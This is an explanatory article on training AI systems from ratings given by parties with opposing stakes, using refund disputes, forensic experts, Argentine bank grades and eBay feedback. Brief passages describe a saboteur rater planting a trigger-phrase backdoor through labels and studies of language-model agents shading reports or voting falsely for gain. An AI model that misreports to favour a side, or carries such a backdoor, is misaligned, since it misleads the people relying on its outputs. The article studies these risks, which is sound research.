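# Learning from feedback supplied by parties with opposing stakes in the outcome

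## Learning from raters who have something to gain

Developers often train AI models by asking people to rate their outputs. Most of these raters are outsiders with no stake in the result, such as a paid worker who compares two summaries of a news article. But some AI systems make or shape decisions between two sides, and the obvious people to ask for ratings are the sides themselves. When a court tool recommends whether to jail a defendant until trial, the defendant and the prosecutor hope for different recommendations. When a lending system sets an interest rate, the borrower pays the interest and the lender collects it. When an online marketplace settles a complaint, any refund to the buyer comes from the seller. If the developer trains the system on ratings from these people, each of them has a reason to give the ratings that benefit them rather than accurate ones.

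A rater's *stake* is what that rater gains or loses from the decision the ratings help produce. Two raters have *opposing stakes* when one's gain from a change in the decision is wholly or partly the other's loss. A buyer and a seller are wholly opposed over the size of a refund. A borrower and a lender are only partly opposed, because they have opposing interests in the rate but both usually lose if the borrower cannot repay. A prosecutor's stake is in office and reputation, not liberty or money, and a conscientious prosecutor shares the defendant's interest in not convicting the innocent.

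### How a model learns from comparisons

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the policy against the reward model. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

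Developers mostly collect feedback as comparisons. The model produces two outputs for the same input, and a rater says which is better. This judgment is called a *preference label*. Developers prefer comparisons because, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so the chosen output may also be wrong, just less so than the other. Some rating screens let raters mark how strongly they prefer one output, but developers often reduce these ratings to "A" or "B" before training.

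The reward model turns these labels into scores. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount, people have used since the 1950s to estimate skill and predict winners in board games and sports. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

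If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Raters should therefore pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and no gap gives 0.5. In training, the developer starts with the labels and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is close to 1.

The formula has no term for who gave the label. In *pooled training*, the developer fits one reward model to everyone's labels without regard to their source, so a 50–50 split always yields a gap of zero. That split could come from a hundred raters who each toss a coin, or from fifty buyers who are certain that A is better and fifty sellers who are certain that B is.

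In the last step, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. No human judges these outputs one by one, so the reward model stands in for the raters, and any bias it learned from their labels becomes part of the training target.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

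Standard practice assumes that raters report what they believe, perhaps with some noise. In Casper and colleagues' formal sketch, a label is a function of the outputs shown, a human whose desires fit some reward function, and random noise. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises earlier work for taking feedback as truthful and leaving out raters' incentives.

The standard picture handles disagreement best when it comes from plain error. Raters get tired, hurry or misread, and Casper and colleagues point out that paying them per example rewards cutting corners. If the mistakes are independent and lean in no particular direction, they will average out as more labels are collected. Real mistakes may not meet those conditions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that the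 inconsistency in them was systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. In their view, many such responses are not preferences at all, because people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion.

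Raters can also disagree because they hold different values. Two careful outsiders may accept the same account of a sale and still differ over whether a seller who hid a defect should pay for the damage or refund the full price. Neither is mistaken, and collecting more labels would not resolve their disagreement. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat preference training on such a population as an implicit vote. They report that common training objectives amount to the Borda count, in which an option earns points for every option that a voter ranks below it.

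A saboteur, by contrast, wants the system to misbehave. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers the harmful output whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. This creates a hidden fault that anyone who knows the phrase can set off later. They say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

A rater with a stake in the outcome differs from one who is careless, has different values or is a saboteur. The buyer in a refund dispute may know the facts perfectly, share the seller's idea of fairness and wish the marketplace well, and still label the larger refund as better. One way to separate these cases is to imagine the same buyer as the seller in the same dispute, with the same evidence. If the label flips, the stake was responsible. A rater with different values would give the same label in both roles, a careless rater's mistakes would not depend on the role, and a saboteur would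 mislabel in either one. The test works whether the rater is lying or has come to believe a convenient story.

In practice, the categories overlap in one respect. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that labelers try to steer the final policy toward their own beliefs and goals, which a person can do out of conviction as easily as for money. Someone who cares strongly about how a model treats strangers also has a reason to exaggerate. A buyer and a seller differ from such raters because they have opposing reasons to exaggerate, and anyone can say in advance which way each will lean.

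### A refund on a $100 sale

Suppose a buyer on a marketplace has paid $100 for an item and complains that it arrived damaged. An AI mediator proposes refunds between $0 and $100, and the buyer and seller rate its proposals. The damage reduced the item's value by $40, and both parties know it. The mediator proposes two refunds, $40 and $70. If the parties are asked which one fits the damage, the honest answer for both is $40, but the buyer has a reason to choose $70 because it would leave them $30 better off.

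*Shading* means moving a report away from what one believes, in the direction of one's stake. It is easiest to see when the report is a number. If a buyer and a seller both believe that $40 is right, a buyer who reports $60 has shaded upward by $20, and a seller who reports $25 has shaded downward by $15. A preference label can't be partly shaded, because the rater can only give the honest label or the other one. Whether shading changes the label depends on which two proposals are being compared. The buyer gains little from a false label when the proposals are $40 and $45, but a good deal when they are $40 and $90.

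The size of each party's stake also depends on how the marketplace uses the ratings. If they help settle the current dispute, both parties have up to $100 at stake. If they only train the mediator for later disputes, a buyer who shops there once has almost nothing to gain, while a merchant with thousands of sales a year will deal with the trained mediator repeatedly, so opposing stakes can be very unequal.

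### What the ratings are for

The buyer who picks $70 has given a false answer if he was asked which refund fits the facts, but not if he was asked which refund he prefers. "Which output is better?" can mean either. The difference seldom matters much when an outsider rates news summaries, but it matters a great deal when the raters are opposed parties. The buyer always prefers a larger refund and the seller a smaller one, so their honest preferences carry no information about the particular case. A designer has to decide what the ratings should reveal before asking whether they are honest.

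One possible target is the facts of the case, such as whether the item was damaged, when, and how badly. This target has a right answer, $40 on the assumptions above, even if nobody outside the dispute can observe it. In some fields a developer can skip the raters and check the output directly. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where a correct solution can serve as the preferred output and an incorrect one as the rejected output. A refund dispute rarely has a known answer to check against. To learn the facts, a developer can use methods for getting the truth from interested witnesses, such as documents that the other side can examine, payments that depend on accuracy, or argument before a neutral judge.

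A designer may instead want the outcome with the highest total welfare, the sum of what it is worth to both parties. If a dollar is worth the same to both, this target cannot determine the size of a pure refund, because moving money from seller to buyer leaves the total unchanged. A refund of $0 is as good as one of $100. The target matters when the options differ in more than who gets the money. If the seller can repair the item for $15 and the repair restores the full $40 of value, the repair adds $25 to the total, which no refund can do. To find such options, the designer needs to know how much each outcome is worth to each party, and a report that "A is better" does not show how much. The designer can use rules for combining reports of value, sometimes with payments that make exaggeration expensive.

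The third target is an outcome that both sides can accept, which depends on what each could get by walking away. Say the buyer could dispute the charge with his bank and expects to get $30 from that after the trouble it takes, while the seller expects a dispute to cost her $55 with fees. Both should then accept any refund between $30 and $55, including $40. If the buyer expected $50 from his bank, he would refuse $40, although it would still match the damage. A mediator that aims at acceptance can reward proposals that both parties approve, and it need not find out who damaged the item. This does not eliminate shading, since a party may turn down a tolerable offer in the hope of a better one.

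For any of these targets, the ideal would be a *strategyproof* rule, under which no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. An and Du measure how far a rule falls short by its regret, the most a participant could gain by lying instead of telling the truth while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Suppose the marketplace asks each party what refund fits the damage and pays the average of the two answers. If both truthfully say $40, the refund is $40. If the buyer's best lie is to say $100, the refund rises to $70, so the buyer's regret is $30. A strategyproof rule has zero regret for every participant and every combination of reports. This is hard to verify because it requires ruling out every possible lie, and An and Du warn that a weak search for profitable lies can make a learned rule look safer than it is.

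Strategyproofness is also not enough by itself. A marketplace that ignored both parties and always refunded $50 would be strategyproof, since no report could change the refund, but it would learn nothing from the reports. Finding rules that respond to what the parties know but not to what they want is the hard part, and researchers have begun to build training algorithms with this aim.

### Neutral judgments and their price

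A designer can also avoid the problem by not asking the parties for feedback. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US non-profit that provides dispute resolution, took this approach with its AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and issue. By the association's account, the judgments behind the system come from neutrals rather than parties. According to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and the arbitrators' reasoning, then refined it with expert-labeled examples and further input from arbitrators. Arbitrators from the association's panel gave feedback during testing, as did construction attorneys, whose work is to represent one side or another. Arbitrators in the pilot program also helped refine how the system identifies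 claims and evaluates evidence, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026).

The service began in November 2025 with two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, and now also takes commercial ones. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties in each case check the system's summaries of their own submissions and comment on its summaries of the case, and those comments go to the human arbitrator. The parties never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A party can still slant a comment on a summary, but the arbitrator knows which side it came from.

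This works because the association had an archive of reasoned decisions to draw on. Few marketplaces have anything like it for $100 complaints, and an arbitrator's time could easily cost more than the sum in dispute. Users are already on the platform and will often rate for free. Casper and colleagues expect tight budgets to push companies toward ratings from their own users, which may produce biased or even poisoned data. Users also have firsthand knowledge of the dispute. The seller saw the item's condition when she packed it and the buyer saw it when he opened the box, while a neutral reviewer who reads the file afterwards knows only what the two of them chose to put in it.

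## How a stake changes what a rater reports

How much of the parties' firsthand knowledge reaches the mediator depends on what they gain and lose by misreporting it.

Suppose a rater believes that the right refund is x and reports r. A simple model gives the rater this payoff:

U(r) = −b(r − x)² + s·r

Here s is what the rater gains when the report goes up by a dollar, so it is positive for the buyer and negative for the seller. The number b measures how much inaccuracy hurts the rater, for whatever reason. Because the gap between report and belief is squared, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. The best report is the one at which another dollar of exaggeration would cost exactly what it brings in. Setting the derivative, −2b(r − x) + s, to zero gives

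r = x + s/(2b)

and the shading is s/(2b).

In the refund dispute, both parties believe that $40 is right. If the marketplace pays the average of their two reports, each extra dollar the buyer reports raises the refund by 50 cents, so s = 0.5. Let b = 0.01, which means that a report $10 away from the buyer's belief costs him the equivalent of $1. His shading is 0.5/0.02 = 25, so he reports $65. The first dollar of exaggeration costs him a cent and earns him 50 cents, but the cost of each further dollar rises until, at $25, it equals the gain. In total, the exaggeration earns him $12.50 and costs him the equivalent of $6.25. The seller, with s = −0.5, reports $15. The average is still $40, but only because the two stakes are equal and opposite.

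The shading does not depend on x. This buyer adds $25 whether the item lost $10 of its value or $60, so his reports still rank the losses correctly, and anyone who knew his s and b could subtract the $25. A marketplace seldom knows either number. Because the scale stops at $100, a buyer who believes the loss was $75 and one who believes it was $100 both report $100. If b falls to 0.001, the formula gives $250 of shading, so every buyer reports $100 and the reports carry no information. When nobody can check a report and it carries no reward or penalty of its own, only conscience keeps b above zero.

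### What moves the two numbers

The size of s is the weight of the rating multiplied by the size of the stake. If the marketplace averages the buyer's report with nine others, s drops to 0.1 and the shading drops to $5. When the ratings only train the mediator, s is close to zero for a one-time buyer but can be far from zero for a merchant. Suppose each dollar the merchant takes off a report lowers the refund in each of 2,000 later disputes by a tenth of a cent. Then s is −2, the formula gives $100 of shading, and she reports $0 whatever the damage.

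Audits raise b, since a rater who exaggerates may now be penalized. Having a reputation to lose or a conscience also raises b. Doubling b halves the shading. Raters also have less room to exaggerate when asked "Is the screen cracked?", which a photograph can settle, than when asked "How much less is it worth?", where nobody could call a generous answer a lie.

Some people are more scrupulous than others, and a marketplace that takes reports at face value rewards the less scrupulous. A scrupulous buyer with b = 0.05 overstates the damage by only $5 and reports $45. The same seller reports $15, so this buyer gets a refund of $30, while the less scrupulous buyer gets $40 for identical damage.

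### Distortion without a false number

A buyer who can only choose between two proposals cannot report $65, so he picks whichever proposal is closer to it. If his label counts as a report of the refund he picked, the payoff above equals −b(r − x − s/(2b))² plus a constant, so he chooses exactly as an honest rater would who believed the figure was $65. His label is false whenever the midpoint of the two proposals lies between $40 and $65. Offered $40 and $70, with a midpoint of $55, he picks $70. Offered $40 and $95, he picks $40, because lying would now lose him more than it gains him. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels would score refunds near $65 highest, even though many of the labels were honest.

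When a label also records the strength of a preference, a party can name the answer it really prefers but misreport how strongly it prefers it. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, model a platform that averages workers' stated probabilities that one answer is better than another. If two workers both think the probability is 60% and one says 100%, the average rises to 80%. Hao and Duan compare this to the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a platform's final forecast. They also point to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, who lie about their background or device to get better-paid work.

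A party can also distort the record with honest ratings by choosing which disputes to rate. For example, a mediator might propose giving buyers $20 too much in half of all disputes and $20 too little in the other half. If buyers rate only the disputes in which they got too little, the record shows a mediator that always proposes too little, and an audit of individual ratings would not detect the problem because each one is honest.

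The seller can also influence which disputes get rated. If she quickly refunds the complaints she is sure to lose, the mediator trains only on the weak ones that remain and learns that complaints are usually weak.

### Experts hired by opposing sides

Courts offer unusually direct evidence because the two sides often hire experts to score the same person on the same instrument. In cases about whether a sexual offender is likely to reoffend, a high risk score helps the prosecution and a low one helps the defence. Field studies of such cases found that when opposing experts scored the same offender, their scores tended to favour the side that hired them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes similar findings from Canada, where researchers compared psychopathy scores from experts working for the Crown, the court and the defence.

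Records of real cases cannot show why experts favor the side that hired them. Neal (2016) points out in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that working for a side may change an expert's judgment, but experts may also choose the side they already agree with, and lawyers may hire sympathetic experts or call only those whose findings help their case.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues isolated the effect of being hired by one side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. Everyone scored the offenders on two standard instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Those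 who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference between the group averages was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means the average expert on the prosecution side scored an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence side did. Other comparisons showed smaller gaps.

According to Otzipka and Volbert, the effect was clearer on the PCL-R, which is less standardised than the Static-99R. The shading formula would predict this, since a slanted score is harder to expose when the instrument leaves more to judgment, and this lowers b. The experts' stake was also indirect. They did not stand to go to prison or win a case themselves, but a fee and the sense of working for one side were enough to separate the two sides' scores.

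Hiring is only part of the explanation, because experts also choose whom they will work for. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty and asked who they would be willing to work for when evaluating a defendant in a capital case. Of these, 140 would work for either side or the court, and 42 would refuse all such cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.04, against 3.33 for the 140 who would accept anyone. The group is small, but it gives the defence some committed opponents of the death penalty whom the prosecution cannot hire. The two sides' experts could therefore differ even if they all reported exactly what they believed.

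Experts can also favour a side in how they present a correct score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who evaluate people under sexually violent predator laws. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to endorse reporting practices that convey the lowest possible risk. Without changing the score, an expert can convey a lower risk by choosing which comparison group's reoffending rate to quote beside it.

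### Banks that regrade their own customers

In 1998, Argentina's banks had three months' notice that competitors would see some of their private ratings. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) examines how the banks changed their ratings during those months.

Every bank had to grade its borrowers from 1, the safest, to 5 and send the grades to the central bank. Missed payments largely determined grades 3 to 5, but the choice between 1 and 2 was up to the bank. That choice was informative, since 3.6% of borrowers graded 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those graded 2. The central bank shared these discretionary grades with other lenders only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total. In April 1998 it announced that it would drop this threshold, and it did so in July. Between April and July, banks knew that competitors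 would see their grades but had not yet seen their competitors' grades, so they could not simply have been learning from each other.

A bank that alone knows a customer is safe can charge more than if its rivals knew too, so it has a reason to hide good news. Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000, whose grades were about to be shared with other banks, with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000, whose grades were already shared. Among top-rated borrowers with a single lender, those whose grades were about to be shared were 3 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be downgraded from 1 to 2 between the announcement of the change and the sharing itself. Before the announcement, the rate of such downgrades had been only 1.1%. Local banks, which had the most private knowledge to protect, accounted for the whole effect.

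Borrowers who owed money to several banks and had a grade of 2 got the opposite treatment. If one lender reveals its doubts about such a borrower, the others may withdraw their loans and cause a default. These borrowers were 8.9 percentage points more likely to move up to 1, against a usual rate of about 16%. The sign of s changed because a bank and its customer, whose interests are opposed when the customer could leave for a rival, have a common interest when the danger is a run by other lenders.

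Because some grades rose while others fell, a supervisor looking for general inflation would have noticed little, and subtracting a single correction from every grade would not have fixed them. The grades became worse at predicting default, as the difference in default rates between borrowers graded 1 and 2 narrowed. The changes also affected who benefited from the reform. Top-rated borrowers with one lender gained access to new credit once their grades were public, but those whose bank had downgraded them before then did not.

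The simple comparison of downgrades is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern of the changes is stronger evidence, because they appeared in the months, banks and types of borrower for which the incentive existed, and disappeared once the grades were public. Giannetti and colleagues found no extra downgrades from 1 to grades 3, 4 or 5, where payment records limit the grade a bank can give. The central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month, but an auditor would struggle to prove that a 2 should have been a 1.

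Before the reform, more borrowers owed slightly over $200,000 than slightly under. Giannetti and colleagues suggest that some borrowers, too, may have chosen to make their ratings visible to others, by borrowing up to the threshold.

### Fear of the other side's reply

On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site posted each rating at once. A buyer who had a bad experience had to fear that the seller would answer a negative rating with one of her own, though he had no stake in praising her.

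*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. If buyers and sellers had rated each other independently, their ratings should have been about equally similar whoever went first. Similarity, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did, where 0 means the ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. When both left a problematic rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers took a median of 0.77 days to answer a negative rating with one of their own, compared with 2.98 days to leave a negative rating after a positive one.

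Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation. In more than 70% of the cases where the buyer complained and the seller left praise, the buyer rated after the seller. Other dissatisfied buyers probably said nothing. Two-thirds of the eBay users in another of Bolton and colleagues' samples had a perfect record, yet Dellarocas and Wood, in an estimate Bolton and colleagues cite, found that about 21% of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied. Retaliation could also lead to a complaint being removed. eBay removed ratings if both parties agreed, so a seller who retaliated gave the buyer a reason to agree.

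In the formula, fear of retaliation adds a positive s to the buyer's rating of the seller. The seller has a similar reason to rate the buyer generously, so both ratings rise even though the two have opposed interests.

One remedy is simultaneous reveal, in which the site hides each rating until both parties have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed, so neither can respond to the other. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, adopted this in May 2005. Across 192,392 transactions, the monthly correlation between the two sides' ratings averaged 0.62 over the 15 months before the switch and 0.21 over the 21 months after. Average ratings did not change significantly, however, so the evidence that retaliation had suppressed complaints there is weaker than the fall in correlation might suggest. Programmers also received fewer ratings than before.

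On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which hid ratings for 21 days, buyers gave a problematic rating 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Buyers left ratings about as often on both sites. Bolton and colleagues warn that other differences between the countries, such as the postal service or local trading habits, could explain part of the gap in problematic ratings.

eBay chose another solution. It kept the open ratings and let buyers add detailed ratings of the seller that she could not answer in kind. One-way systems avoid retaliation most directly, but reciprocity also gives people a reason to rate good transactions. On Amazon's German site, where effectively only buyers rate, they did so in roughly 41% of sales, about half the rate on eBay's platforms.

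An AI mediator could easily hide each party's rating from the other. This would protect a buyer who fears the seller's reply, but he would still have a stake in the refund, and so the same reason to report $65.

### Lying and believing

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) separates three people whom a court might see as the same biased expert: a hired gun, someone who unconsciously slants testimony to be a good member of the team, and an outlier whose sincere views happen to suit the client. Only a hired gun knowingly reports something other than what he believes. The shading formula describes him well. To cover a team member too, it needs another term, m, for the amount by which taking a side has moved the belief itself:

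r = x + m + s/(2b)

Suppose the buyer, annoyed at having lost money, has come to believe that the damage was worth $50, so m is 10. With the same stake as before, he reports $75. A severe enough penalty for lying would remove the $25 of shading, but he would still report $50 because he sincerely believes it.

The evidence suggests that deliberate misreporting and sincere bias are both common. Deliberate misreporting fits the Argentine banks best, because they did not act on their own downgrades, leaving loan amounts unchanged on average. The borrowers they downgraded also turned out no more likely to default than those who kept their rating of 1. The experts seem more sincere. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively, and he said in Pacific Standard's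 *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". Such self-description is weak evidence, since experts who deliberately skewed their scores would also claim to be objective, and the experiment did not measure whether experts believed the scores they gave. eBay's sellers probably belong in both groups, since Bolton and colleagues think that some retaliated in anger and others to deter future complaints.

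Penalties for lying, simultaneous reveal and strategyproof rules all remove the gain from misreporting one's belief. They can reduce s/(2b), the gap between report and belief, to zero, but they don't affect m, the bias in the belief itself. Paying for accuracy may help a little more if it leads a partisan to look at the evidence again, which he will do only if he already suspects he is wrong.

Asking people to reason more carefully has had little success in reducing the effect of a stake. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's representative or the court. Half used a structured method in which they listed the evidence, marked how well each item fitted three competing explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The source of the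 letter did not significantly change how credible participants rated the allegation (p = 0.06), but it did change which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1, where every item chosen favours the defence, to +1, the two opposed groups differed by 0.19. The structured method had no significant effect on either measure. However, the shift in evidence only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the sample was smaller than first planned, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the method. Two earlier projects they review, which asked participants to consider both sides or alternative scenarios, also had little or no success.

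Keeping raters from knowing which side they are on can address sincere bias. A court can do this by giving an expert the case file without naming the client. A marketplace can't hide a buyer's role from the buyer, but it can ask narrower questions, such as when the parcel arrived and which part is broken, that leave less room for partisan judgment. It can also estimate each role's typical bias from disputes whose facts later became known, then subtract it from new reports. This corrects for both lies and sincere bias as long as the typical bias stays stable.

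### AI agents that rate for a side

Buyers and sellers may soon have their own AI agents do the rating. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to test whether such an agent would misreport when it could gain by doing so. The benchmark consists of 600 small elections under five voting rules, and in half of them one voter can gain by submitting a false ballot. The language model plays that voter and sees everyone else's ballot, while a program checks every ballot the model could have cast.

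In an example with three voters, the model is assigned the preference c first, then b, then a. The other two vote for a and b, and ties go to a. If the model votes honestly for c, all three options tie and a, its last choice, wins. It can get its second choice by voting for b instead. The benchmark separately scores whether a model misses such an opportunity, finds it, or votes falsely when it has nothing to gain. Voting at random exploits 22% of the real opportunities. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report such baselines but no results for language models, so the benchmark does not yet show how often models vote falsely.

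Other experiments had mixed results. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models rank their preferences in simulated job and school markets. The models told the truth substantially more often than human subjects had under comparable rules. But one rule under which lying never helps did not always produce more truthful rankings than another under which it sometimes does. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that truthfulness in a sealed-bid auction varied by model, even though bidding honestly was the best strategy under the auction's rules.

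Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of shading in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They showed eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, a true value between 0 and 1 and asked for a message to a receiver who wanted to match it. The payoff rule gave the model a bias by rewarding it most when the receiver chose the true value plus a fixed amount between 0 and 0.12. That amount corresponds to s/(2b), and 0.12 would be $12 on the refund scale.

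The models reported the exact true value when they had no bias, and typically reported the true value plus their bias when they had one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they stated fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made a negligible difference. Game theory predicts vaguer messages, because a receiver who expects exaggeration will discount a precise number. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative message that a receiver could still believe would state only whether the value was above or below 0.26. The newer reasoning models could produce intervals of this kind when told how many to use, but did not do so unprompted.

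Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the simulated receiver had learned from past messages and true values how much to subtract. They add that vagueness would not have helped the models against that receiver either, so the experiment cannot show what the models would do when vagueness did help. The result also depends on the receiver having those true values. A receiver that took the numbers at face value, as pooled training does with ratings, would have chosen exactly what the models' payoff rule favoured.

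## When opposing biases cancel and when they add up

A marketplace that does not correct reports for bias can still set the right refund if it uses reports from both the buyer and the seller. The buyer's $65 and the seller's $15 average to the true loss of $40, and the marketplace does not need to know how much either party misstated the loss.

Opposing biases cancel only if the two errors are the same size. Both parties must have equal stakes and care equally about accuracy, or the one with the larger stake must care proportionately more about accuracy. The two sides must also supply equal numbers of reports. If buyers supply three reports for every one from a seller, and each report is shaded by $25, the average is $52.50, which is off by $12.50.

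The limits of the scale can also distort the average. Suppose the loss is $40 and the seller subtracts $50 while the buyer still adds $25. The seller would report −$10, but the scale stops at $0, so the average is $32.50. Even when both shade by $25, the average is right only for losses between $25 and $75. If the item arrived undamaged, the buyer claims $25, the seller reports $0, and the buyer collects $12.50 despite having lost nothing. If it was destroyed, the reports are $100 and $75, and the buyer gets $87.50 for a $100 loss.

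Averaging treats lies and sincere mistakes the same way, so the biases of two partisans who honestly lean the same distance in opposite directions cancel just as well as deliberate distortions would. The usual explanation of why crowds guess well requires more. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, it assumes that individuals are right on average and that their errors are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Buyers and sellers in a dispute are unlikely to be right on average, so the accuracy of their combined estimate depends on whether the two sides lean equally.

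### Averaging when both sides know the rule

So far each party has shaded its report by a fixed amount, whatever the other does. Parties who know that the marketplace averages their reports can do better. Suppose that neither minds misreporting, and that each cares only about how close the refund comes to an ideal figure, $70 for the buyer and $20 for the seller. If both report their ideals, the refund is $45. The buyer wants more, so he raises his report to $100, which brings the refund to $60. The seller then drops hers to $0, and the refund falls to $50. Both would still like to move it, but his report is already at the top of the scale and hers is at the bottom.

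The refund is $50 whether the loss is $10, $40 or $60, as long as the buyer's ideal refund stays above $50 and the seller's stays below it. Under that condition the biases cancel, but the refund carries no information about the size of the loss.

*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives the general result for any number of raters with any weights. The calculation ranks the raters from highest ideal to lowest and keeps a running total of their weights, leaving out the last total, which is always 100%. The outcome is the median of the ideals and the running totals. Two equally weighted raters have one running total, 50%, or $50 on the refund scale, so the outcome is the median of $20, $50 and $70, which is $50. If the marketplace gives the buyer three times the seller's weight, the running total becomes $75 and the median of $20, $70 and $75 is $70.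 The buyer gets this refund, his ideal, by reporting about $93.

The facts can still affect the refund if they are strong enough to move both parties' ideal refunds to the same side of $50. Suppose the item is so badly broken that even the seller thinks $60 is proper, while the buyer wants $90. The buyer reports $100, the seller reports $20, and the refund is $60. The marketplace then learns what the seller thinks but nothing about what the buyer thinks.

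Renault and Trannoy still see some merit in the rule because it resists extreme outcomes. In a large population whose average ideal is exactly in the middle of the scale, strategic voting moves the result by at most about a fifth of the scale. They also point to a French tax that works like a weighted average. Firms must pay it but may choose which schools and training programs receive the money. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, though doing so presumably also reduces their paperwork.

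Laboratory evidence is mostly consistent with this. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, put 135 students in Cyprus into groups of five that had to settle on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and that target. Everyone knew all five targets and could watch the others' votes change in real time. When the group's number was the average of the votes, most votes were at either end of the scale. When honest and strategic voting would have led to different numbers, the outcomes were a weighted average of the two predictions, with 77% of the weight on the strategic one and 23% on the honest one.

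Throwing out the highest and lowest votes, as figure skating does with judges' scores, did not help. If three of five raters report $100 and two report $0, the average is $60. Trimming leaves two reports of $100 and one of $0, which raises the average to $67. In the experiment, trimmed outcomes lay about 20 points from the centre of the scale, compared with 16 for the plain average. Louis and colleagues found clearly more honest voting only when they kept just the middle vote.

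How much people exaggerate seems to depend on whether they can see that it helps them. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems*, had people divide a budget among several projects and found the predicted extreme proposals where the best strategy was easy to identify. An earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, cited by Renault and Trannoy, found no strong misreporting, and its outcomes fell between those expected from honest and strategic reports. Merchants who handle disputes every week have more practice than students in a laboratory, so they may exaggerate more.

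### Labels that split

Preference labels lose information even when both sides shade by a fixed, equal amount. Suppose the loss is $40 and each side shades by $25. The buyer labels as if the right figure were $65, and the seller as if it were $15. Offered $30 and $50, the buyer picks $50 and the seller picks $30. The labels would split 50–50 in the same way if the loss were $20 or $60, although averaging the two parties' own figures would recover each of these losses or come close. The parties agree only on proposals that are far off, such as $80 against $100, where both pick $80. A mediator can learn from this that $100 is too much, but not whether to offer $30 or $50.

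When the two sides supply unequal numbers of labels, the reward model mistakes the imbalance for quality. The Bradley–Terry formula can be turned round to give the score gap from the share p of labels that favour A:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

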